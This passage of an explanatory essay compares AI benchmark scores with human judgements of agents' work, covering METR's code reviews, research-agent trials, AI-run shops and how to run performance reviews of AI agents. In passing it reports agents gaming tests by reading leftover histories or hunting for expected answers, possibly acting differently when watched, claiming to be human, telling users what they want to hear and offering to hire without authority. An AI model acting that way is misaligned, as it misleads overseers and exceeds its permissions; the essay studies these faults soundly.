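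Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. None of those four included adequate tests of its own, three had inadequate documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. METR estimated, very roughly, that each would take a person 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time the original maintainer had spent on the whole task. An equivalent at the wholesaler might be a payment of the right amount to the right supplier, but without the reference number and delivery note an auditor would need.

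METR's earlier study relied on its own staff, who weren't the projects' maintainers, and covered only one model and a handful of tasks. METR (2026) therefore recruited four maintainers from three projects for a larger study, in which they reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the changes had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written a change.

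The reviewers also assessed 47 changes written by people that the projects had already merged, and approved only 68 per cent. METR counted that approval rate as a score of 100, so a model with a 34 per cent approval rate would score 50. Even after this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower with human reviewers than with the automatic tests. About half of the models' changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

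The maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't solve the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of changes that people would accept hardly rose, but many that would previously have failed the tests were now rejected only for poor code quality. A pass rate would not show this progress, but a manager would notice it, since correct work that is badly presented is easier to fix than incorrect work.

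METR notes that the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer normally revises the work after getting comments. It thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, and it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of passing review.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that the tests in these projects often check for one particular change, so they can reject a different solution that works just as well, which would make scores too low. In METR's sample, however, maintainers looked at 27 problems where an AI's change had failed the tests, and the tests had rejected a valid solution in only one. Strict tests were a much smaller problem than lenient ones in these three projects, though they may matter more in others.

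A newer benchmark scores code on whether it meets reviewers' standards, not just on whether it works. According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), the AI company Cognition recruited more than 20 maintainers to set out what they would require before merging a change. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4 per cent on the hardest group of tasks. That figure isn't comparable with METR's, because the tasks were harder.

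### Research with no answer key

For a software change, the automatic tests and the reviewers at least agree on what the program should do, but in research, part of the job is deciding what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do this by giving them the central questions of two papers that weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings, much as Hawkins had recommended. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when changes in a table's data make a model's predictions unreliable.

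Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, separate credits for experiments, a computer and web access. It had to produce a paper worthy of a leading AI conference. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version as a conference reviewer would, on a scale from 1 ("strong reject") to 6 ("strong accept"). The agents' papers got a 2 and a 1.

The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, repairing broken computing environments and compiling complete papers. This surprised the team, as nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents would have scored excellently on a benchmark that measured only engineering.

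The agents did badly at deciding what to do next. The agent on the personas project planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents came up with ideas similar to the original authors', then dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. Their negative results didn't justify their conclusions. One reviewer compared the reasoning to "proof by example", because the agent had tried a few signals and concluded that no useful signal existed.

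The agents could also send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later raised, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they needed to change the experiments. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so a conference would have rejected them without review.

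Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches to the questions. The team also helped the agents by fixing a fault in the harness, extending the deadline by a day and asking for clearer writing. When the team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, nearly all the same failures appeared. The study is strong evidence that these agents failed at these questions, but weak evidence of how often agents would fail at research in general.

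The study presents its method as a complement to automatic tests, because experts take days to grade a single paper. The method also doesn't apply to all research. The study leaves open how much of the progress at AI companies depends on open-ended questions and how much on improving a number that a computer can check, which agents already do well.

### Running a shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, have put AI systems in charge of real shops to see how they cope. An agent writing a research paper can stop after the deadline, but one running a shop has to open again the next morning with the stock, prices and promises it had the night before.

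Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first, a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran the store for about a month. The model lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the next phase. The company switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and gave it customer records, a web browser and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. The report doesn't give a total profit. At one point the business had taken in $2,649 of its $15,000 target for the quarter.

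One of the most useful changes was a procedure requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were more realistic. Adding an AI chief executive helped less. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. The two agents sometimes chatted through the night about "eternal transcendence", and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

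Anthropic says better prompts reduced the unwise discounts, but also that its staff had grown tired of asking for them, which may explain some of the improvement. Staff still found new ways to trick the agents. One persuaded them to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which American law forbids, and they cancelled it only after someone told them it was illegal. When another reported shoplifting, Claudius offered to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, even though it had no authority to hire. Wall Street Journal reporters got the agent running their own machine to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

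Andon Labs also has a simulated version of this work, Vending-Bench, which is much easier to repeat. Anthropic cites the limits of such simulations as one reason for running a real shop. The designers of a simulation have to think of situations in advance, so they can miss ones that nobody expected, such as the one involving onion futures.

Andon Labs then gave an agent, Luna, the much larger job of running a shop in San Francisco at a profit. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders' real aim is to find out what such agents can and can't handle. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna made scheduling mistakes and large unnecessary orders within two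 weeks of the shop's opening.

The shop, Andon Market, lost about $13,000 in its early weeks, according to Bloomberg figures in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. After four months it had lost $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which cites the New York Times. Rent for those four months comes to $30,000, which could account for nearly half of the loss.

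Luna's treatment of its staff is more informative than the balance. It approved every request for time off, including some at such short notice that the shop had to close. Any one of these approvals might have looked kind and sensible in a test, but the trouble came from approving all of them.

Luna had also written an attendance policy, then lost track of it while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and reconsider whether the employee was a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal only after this prompt, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision. Stan writes that Luna had issued warnings and arranged extra training in the months before, but Entrepreneur reports that it had answered lateness only with phrases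 such as "no worries".

A test could have asked Luna to write an attendance policy, and Luna would probably have passed. The test could also have given Luna the policy and the employee's record and asked what to do. In the shop, Luna had to remember that the policy existed and notice that it applied, without being prompted.

The loss is harder to interpret, because no human manager ran a similar shop for comparison. Many new shops lose money in their first months, and this one has an expensive lease and an unusual selection of books and candles. Stan reports that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which isn't one of the strongest current models, and the founders plan to switch to better ones as they appear. Early success would be just as hard to interpret. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers the first two weeks of a Stockholm café run by another of the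 company's agents, but many people might visit once because an AI runs it.

### Context, standards and time

Missing context probably explains some of the rejected software changes, but it doesn't seem to explain the whole gap between scores and work. A new employee also makes mistakes until someone explains how the firm does things. A project's conventions are like the wholesaler's rule about pallet deposits, and one comment from a maintainer might be enough to correct an agent that breaks them. But METR checked the 18 tasks in its first study and believed that an agent could solve them without any private information. The projects were well documented and their developers discussed everything in public, so the agent had access to the standards it failed to meet.

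A lack of information is an even weaker explanation for the research agents' failure. They had the conference's review form, the page limit and repeated criticism of their drafts. They needed to recognise which criticisms were fatal, and more information wouldn't necessarily have helped with that. The ring with the crude prongs is a similar case, because a professional jeweller wouldn't need the client to explain that the stone should look secure.

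Differences in standards can therefore appear even in short tasks, while the effects of time appear only when an agent has to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions. The Remote Labor Index found that projects which took people longer weren't harder for AI, yet Luna had trouble with a policy that would take a few minutes to write. Completing a long task and holding a job for a long time seem to be different problems. An agent might make a forty-hour animation using only the project's files, but need to remember a rule from three months earlier to make a five-minute decision about an employee's lateness.

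None of these studies clearly separates the causes. Kirgis and colleagues' agents ignored instructions about how long to explore, but they may have forgotten them over several days or used poor judgement on the first day. An evaluator could learn more by giving agents the same work in three ways: once with only the instructions, once with a reviewer's comments and a chance to revise, and once as part of a longer series of tasks in which earlier decisions still applied. METR has suggested doing part of this by comparing how long people and agents take to produce a finished change when both can respond to review.

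AI is clearly getting better at work that people judge. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in less than eight months, and in most weeks Claudius no longer lost money. But automatic scores have been rising too, so the gap between them and human verdicts could stay the same or grow. In METR's second study, the share of changes that maintainers would merge rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score. METR considers this weak evidence, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the models that were the best of their time. The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index also became less accurate at assessing newer models' work, perhaps because these models are better at producing work that looks finished.

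A high benchmark score would give the wholesaler good reason to try a system, but would not justify adopting it without a trial. A new model might score ten points higher because it makes fewer wrong entries or because its wrong entries are harder to spot, and the manager would have to check the accounts to find out which.

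## What a performance review of an AI system can measure

A single check of the April accounts wouldn't show whether the AI clerk could keep the job. Firms review their staff over months, and several companies now say they do the same with AI agents. But managers' ratings are a rough measure even of people, and reviewing AI systems raises some additional problems.

### A review from March to May

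The wholesaler's review could have seven steps.

| Step | What happens | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Job description | The manager lists the clerk's duties and the payments that need her approval | Nothing yet, but it sets the limits of the clerk's independence |
| Goals | She asks for no double payments, fewer than one wrong entry in 200 and no more than two questions a day | Nothing yet |
| Probation | In March she checks every entry before any money leaves the bank | Whether the clerk can do the basic work |
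| Logged work | The harness records every entry, question, note and correction | Independence |
| Ratings | The manager, a colleague in accounts and the warehouse supervisor separately rate a sample of the work | Judgement and communication |
| Feedback | The manager explains the clerk's mistakes to it in writing | Nothing yet |
| Second review | At the end of May she looks for the same mistakes and for new cases of the same kind | Memory and learning |

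The manager should write down the goals before the clerk starts, because once she has seen the work she may choose goals that it happens to meet. The log should also include the manager's own time, because perfect accounts aren't much of an achievement for the clerk if the manager spends an hour every evening correcting them.

A second review can show whether the clerk has learned on the job, which a single long test can't. An invoice with a pallet deposit would show whether the clerk remembers the correction it was given in March, and one with a deposit on gas bottles would show whether it learned the general rule. The manager should also include a pallet charge that the haulier won't refund, since a clerk that treats every invoice with the word "pallet" as a deposit has learned the wrong rule. A copy of the clerk with its memory wiped could process the same invoices, to check whether any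 improvement is just due to easier work.

The clerk has to receive feedback the way an employee would. If an engineer rewrites the clerk's instructions after the first review, better results in May show that the engineer understood the problem. The wholesaler might be just as happy with those results, but it should count the engineer's hours as supervision and not credit the clerk with learning.

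### How companies review their agents

The closest published case to this procedure is at Asymbl, a company that helps firms manage human and AI workers together. Asymbl has about 170 people and 200 AI agents, and according to Salesforce's *Your AI Agent Needs a Performance Review. Here's How to Give One*, the agents have job descriptions, targets and regular reviews. One of them, Teddy, runs on a platform that Salesforce sells, so Salesforce has a commercial interest in the account. Teddy reads emails from possible customers, decides which are worth pursuing and tries to arrange meetings with human salespeople. Each week the sales staff go through Teddy's emails line by line and comment on its tone and on when it should have pushed for a meeting.

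These are real repeated assessments, but people seem to do most of the learning. When an agent misses a goal, a manager studies the failed session and edits the script that controls how the agent reasons and acts. When another agent, Bradley, turned in the chief executive's weekly briefing without any new data analysis, Asymbl added human and automatic checks to Bradley's workflow. If an employer added such checks after a clerk's mistake, the next briefing would probably be better, but this wouldn't show that the clerk had improved. Asymbl reports a 3,789 per cent return on Teddy but hasn't published a comparison of Teddy's emails before and after the coaching.

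Salesforce watches the agent on its own customer help site even more closely. Salesforce's *You're Live with Agentforce* describes monitoring every 15 minutes, weekly performance reviews and a broader monthly check. The team judges whether answers are complete, relevant and correct, partly with AI judges. Salesforce's *How Do You Know if Your AI Agent Is Doing a Good Job?* gives one of the few published results from a second assessment. In a test early in the year, the agent scored 59 per cent for answer quality, against a baseline of 60. Staff discovered that it was inventing web addresses and, here too, made the correction themselves. The agent then scored 67 per cent in another test. Salesforce doesn't give the number of questions, so it's hard to know how much of the eight-point rise was due to chance.

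The company also had trouble deciding what to score. It began with whole conversations, but an agent could answer one question well and the next badly. Single questions lacked context, so it settled on groups of similar exchanges and scored each group from 1 to 5. The wholesaler would have the same difficulty. Each invoice from the packaging firm might look like a small slip, and only a rater who saw several together would expect the clerk to have noticed the pattern.

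The definition of success can also make an agent look better than it is. Salesforce counts a "resolution" when a conversation ends without a handover to a human, so a customer who got a useless answer and gave up would apparently count as resolved. Salesforce separately counts the customers who confirm that the agent solved their problem, and an employer should pay more attention to that number.

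Cognition, which sells the AI software engineer Devin, published *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025) as a one-off report. The company first tried to grade Devin on the kind of grid that firms use for engineers, but gave up because Devin was senior-level at understanding code but junior-level at carrying out work. Human engineers' skills tend to cluster around one level, but an AI clerk's may not, so the wholesaler should rate each duty separately and be wary of any overall grade.

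Cognition instead listed Devin's strengths and weaknesses, with figures from customers. Users had merged 67 per cent of Devin's proposed changes, up from 34 per cent the year before. Cognition also admitted that Devin usually does worse when someone gives it more instructions after it has started a task, whereas a manager can coach a junior engineer through a problem. This is a serious weakness in a system that is supposed to work like an employee, and Cognition deserves credit for disclosing it. The company also used Devin to collect figures for the report, which is a reason to have someone else check them.

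OpenAI (2026) goes furthest in describing agents that would learn from being assessed. Its Frontier platform, announced in February, gives "AI coworkers" onboarding, memories of past work, feedback and their own permissions. Built-in evaluation is meant to show both the agents and their managers what is working. Frontier is a tool for running reviews, but the announcement contains no results from one. Its customer examples are mostly about time saved, such as finding the cause of a failed hardware test in minutes instead of about four hours.

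Other companies borrow only the term "performance review". Roo Code's *Score Agents Like Employees, Not Like Models* (2025), by a company that makes coding agents, recommends designing coding tests like a software engineer's performance review. Graders would score an agent on whether it keeps going without unnecessary stops, keeps track of its instructions, explains its plans and tests its own work. A manager would care about all of these, and many benchmarks don't measure them. But this is a better task benchmark rather than a performance review, because the agent could start every task with no memory of earlier ones and never receive its grade.

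### Repeated trials instead of a long record

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains how to test agents without real users. An evaluator defines a task, has the agent attempt it several times, and applies one or more graders to each attempt. A grader may be a program, another AI model or a person. Programs are cheap and consistent but can reject valid answers that the programmer didn't expect. AI graders can handle more open-ended work, although people have to check their grades. Anthropic treats expert human judgement as the standard, but human grading is slow and expensive.

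Repeating a task shows how reliable the agent is. An agent that succeeds 75 per cent of the time has about a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts, but only a 42 per cent chance of succeeding all three times. The first figure may be enough for a programmer who can pick the best of three solutions. The wholesaler needs the second, because each payment to a supplier has to be right the first time. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) similarly argues that variation between attempts is important information about an agent, which an average can hide.

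Anthropic recommends starting each test attempt in a clean environment. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of changes left over from earlier attempts. This spoils a benchmark result because the attempts are no longer independent. But a clerk who looks up how she handled the last disputed invoice is doing her job properly, so a performance review can't use the same rules as a benchmark.

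Sources also differ on whether to grade an agent's method. Anthropic advises evaluators to grade what an agent produced rather than the exact steps it took, because agents often find good approaches that nobody anticipated. Kathy Baxter, an AI architect in Salesforce's ethics office, says an agent that reaches the right outcome by the wrong process is a liability. Both are right about different parts of the clerk's job. It doesn't matter whether the clerk reads the order or the delivery note first, but a correct payment wouldn't excuse breaking into a supplier's email. The job description should leave most steps open and list the few that are forbidden.

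Automatic graders can be badly wrong too. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991 followed by more digits. With the faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95 per cent. Anthropic therefore tells its staff not to trust a score until somebody has read some of the transcripts. A manager who reads the clerk's log is making a similar check, but she also has to rely on her own judgement of what she reads.

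### How much managers agree

Psychologists measure agreement between supervisors by asking two of them to rate the same employees and calculating the correlation between their ratings. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that one supervisor's ratings don't help predict the other's. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, combined the results of many studies and found an average correlation of 0.52 for overall performance. Peers appeared to agree less than supervisors did. Raters were more consistent with their own ratings than with other people's, so a manager can feel sure of her judgement and still differ considerably from another manager.

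*An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) is more encouraging. It covers 132 samples and gives very large studies less influence. It found an average reliability of 0.65, with 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other staff, and recommends that researchers use figures for particular jobs rather than a single average. On these figures, a clerk should be easier to rate than someone who runs a shop. Supervisors also tend to agree less when a rating will affect somebody's pay or promotion than when it is for research, and the wholesaler's ratings would decide whether the clerk stayed.

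More raters help. If one rater has reliability r, the Spearman-Brown formula, which two psychologists published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.52, two raters have a reliability of 1.04 ÷ 1.52, or about 0.68, and four have a reliability of 2.08 ÷ 2.56, or about 0.81. If r is 0.68, as for non-managers in the later analysis, two raters are enough to reach 0.81.

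The formula assumes that the raters are equally good and that their errors are unrelated. Four copies of an AI judge would break the second assumption, because they might all overrate the same neat but incorrect report. El Filali and Bedar warn that AI judges add their own biases to an evaluation. Four copies could therefore agree almost perfectly and be little better than one. The wholesaler would learn more from one AI judge and one experienced bookkeeper than from the four copies.

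*Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) analysed ratings of two groups of more than 2,000 managers, each rated by two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and themselves. The raters' personal tendencies, such as being generous or harsh, accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in one group and 53 per cent in the other. The managers' performance accounted for only 21 and 25 per cent. These ratings were meant to help managers develop, so the percentages may not apply to clerks. But if the AI clerk's rating improved after a new manager took over, the wholesaler should first suspect that the new manager rates more generously.

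Two supervisors can disagree about an employee and both be right. In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability in Supervisor Ratings*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues give the example of one supervisor who sees an employee with clients and another who sees the same employee organising deliveries. The employee may be better at one than the other. To estimate how much this matters, they used data from assessment centres, where trained raters watch people do several exercises. About 34 to 38 per cent of the variation there reflected real differences between exercises. When they treated a similar share of the disagreement between supervisors as information rather than error, reliability came closer to accepted standards. The correction is plausible, but the share it relies on was measured in assessment centres and not in supervisor ratings.

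Scullen and colleagues found that a rater's position, such as boss or subordinate, made only a small difference. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* disputes this, which matters for choosing raters. If position does make a difference, the warehouse supervisor, who gets the clerk's questions about missing cartons, could add something that a second accounts manager would miss.

Jackson and colleagues also found that separate skills, such as teamwork or customer focus, accounted for 1 to 11 per cent of the variation. A form with boxes for accuracy, initiative and communication may therefore mostly record one general impression three times. The manager should count whatever she can, such as double payments, repeated mistakes and unnecessary questions, and use ratings only for what she can't. For example, reasonable people could disagree about whether the clerk was right to upset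 a good supplier over £12.

### How much work the judge has to see

Even if every judge agreed, a small amount of work could give a misleading result. Suppose the wholesaler counts an invoice as a success only if nobody has to correct it or step in, and the human clerk achieves this 85 per cent of the time. The manager would accept an AI clerk that was less than 5 percentage points worse. She wants no more than a 5 per cent chance of accepting one that is really 5 points worse, and an 80 per cent chance of accepting one that is just as good. The number of invoices she needs from each clerk is approximately:

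2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ d²

Here p is the success rate of 0.85 and d is the margin of 0.05. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent chance. The result is about 630 invoices each for the AI clerk and the human. At 20 invoices a day, each would need more than six weeks.

A judge who watched one job for a few days, as in Ng's test, would see far less. In three days each clerk would handle 60 invoices. With the same risks, the judge could then rule out only a difference of about 16 points, that is, a system that succeeded 69 per cent of the time against the human's 85. The judge could identify a hopeless clerk in a few days, but couldn't show that a promising one was as good as a person. Extra judges wouldn't fix this, because they would all see the same 60 invoices. A single judge's habits would still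 affect the results, however many invoices there were.

The wholesaler's real goal is stricter than 85 per cent. If both clerks made one wrong entry in 200 and the manager would tolerate a difference of no more than half a percentage point, she would need roughly 2,500 invoices from each, or about six months' work. The formula is less accurate for such rare errors, so this is only a rough guide. A three-month review could easily miss a rise in serious mistakes.

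There is even less evidence of learning, because each correction applies to only a few invoices. If the clerk handled just 12 deposits in May and got them all right, its true error rate on deposits could still be as high as about 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The manager could add invented deposits to get a clearer answer, provided the clerk couldn't tell them from real ones and no real money moved.

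### Problems that human employees don't pose

If the provider replaced the AI clerk's model in April, the first rating would describe a different system from the one at work in May. Similarly, Devin's merge rate doubled over a year in which Cognition kept developing the product, so the rise doesn't show that Devin learned from its work as an employee would.

For such changes, Anthropic recommends a regression suite, a set of tasks the agent already does well and should keep passing nearly every time. The wholesaler could build one from old invoices and all the manager's corrections, and run it before a new model handles any payments. Anthropic says that 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures are a good start. But the suite covers only mistakes that somebody has already noticed, so the new model should also have its own short probation. The manager should record the date of the change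 and avoid averaging results from before and after it.

Copies of an AI clerk would also share its faults. Brandon Metcalf, Asymbl's chief executive, says that if the company needed ten Teddys, it would increase the capacity of the one it has instead of building nine more. A single review would then cover ten times as much work, saving a lot of supervision. But ten copies might all misbook the same crate deposit, an error that one of ten human clerks might catch because people make different mistakes.

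Shared faults also make a large sample less informative. The calculation above treats every invoice as independent evidence. If the invoices come in batches of ten from the same supplier and the results within a batch have a correlation of 0.2, the standard correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8. The manager would then need more than 1,750 invoices instead of 630. This applies to human clerks as well, but copying an AI clerk spreads its habits over much more of the firm's work. She should sample many suppliers and kinds of invoice, and not treat ten copies as ten separate clerks. Baxter advises placing checks where errors are common or can't be undone, because errors may otherwise build up unseen. At the wholesaler, a person or a different model could confirm every change of bank details before any money is sent.

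An AI clerk might behave differently when it can tell it is being assessed. People are also more careful during an appraisal, but few can stay that careful for three months, whereas a system could in principle be careful with every invoice that looked like a test and careless with the rest. In METR's software tests, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes went looking for the expected answers, so a model's attention to scoring can already distort results. The best precaution is to avoid any recognisable test period. The clerk should know the goals but not which invoices will be assessed. The manager could choose finished invoices at random from the log and send her invented ones through the ordinary mailbox. If the clerk did much better on the invented invoices than on similar real ones, the manager should rely on the results from the real ones.

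The clerk might also get a better rating than its work deserves, even without meaning to deceive anyone, because it writes the explanations that its raters read, and a fluent explanation can make a poor decision look sensible. Nancy Xu, who manages AI products at Salesforce, warns that some agents tell users what they want to hear. A clerk like that would be pleasant to work with but might approve whatever its manager seemed to favour. Raters should therefore look at the payments and accounts before they read the clerk's messages, and at least one rater should never have worked with it. The wholesaler could also mix the AI clerk's entries with a person's and remove the names, as METR did with software changes. This would be harder with emails, because the raters might recognise the style.

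Outsiders can't repeat the review, because they can't give another system the same spring's work at the same wholesaler. They usually can't see the records either, because these contain prices and bank details. Sometimes they can check a related figure. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents' public activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, found that users merged 60.3 per cent of Devin's public proposals in eight weeks from late June to mid-August 2026. Cognition's figure of 67 per cent doesn't necessarily conflict with this. It came from an earlier period and probably a different mix of projects, since Cognition's customers include large banks.

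Amplifying also found that only 4.9 per cent of Devin's merged changes had a review recorded on GitHub before the merge. Somebody may well have read the others without leaving a record, but a merge is still weaker evidence of quality than it sounds. A company that reports a merge rate should also report who looked at the changes.

When an agent is open to the public, an outsider can do a second review. A writer for Salesforce Ben, an independent site about Salesforce's products, asked Salesforce's help agent questions that the site had asked it before. The first time it was asked how to reset a password, the agent gave instructions for several products but not for the main one. The second time, it gave the right instructions, and the writer scored it 10 out of 10. The test was tiny, but Salesforce didn't choose the questions or the marks.

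For private work, the employer could publish the job description, the goals, the versions of the model and harness, the number of invoices, and how often people stepped in. An auditor could inspect the rest in confidence. El Filali and Bedar argue that test sets, pass marks and grading rules should be open to audit too, because without such records people end up justifying their decisions afterwards. Other wholesalers could follow the same procedure with their own invoices. Their results wouldn't match the first exactly, but if the system did well at five firms and badly at a sixth, they could investigate why.

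### Whether to keep the benchmarks

There is a good case for replacing benchmarks with performance reviews. If the question is whether a system can hold a job, it seems odd to keep measuring something else because it is easier to measure.

But reviews are too slow and imprecise for some purposes. A wholesaler choosing among 20 systems can't give each one a three-month trial with access to its bank account. It could test all 20 on old invoices in an afternoon, reject most, and try out the best one or two. Benchmarks are also better for comparing two versions of a model, since two reviews might differ because of the manager or the season. According to Anthropic, companies with good tests can adopt a new model in days, while others need weeks.

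The wholesaler should therefore use both the benchmark and the review, and base the decision to keep the clerk on the review. Mistakes found in the review can become new benchmark tasks, so that the next model has to handle crate deposits before it starts work. Each review will still need some new cases, because staff will adjust the clerk to pass the ones they know about. If the benchmark score rises while the review results get worse, the manager should check the invoices before concluding that the model is at fault. Zachary Stauber, who works on Salesforce's help agent, says bad data is the most common problem his team finds. An AI clerk can't match an invoice to an order that somebody typed in wrongly.

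Even a good review would cover only one job, so a claim about general ability would need reviews of several. If each comparison needed 630 pieces of work from the AI system and 630 from people, five jobs would require more than 3,000 from each. Any work that couldn't be scored by counting would also need at least two raters.
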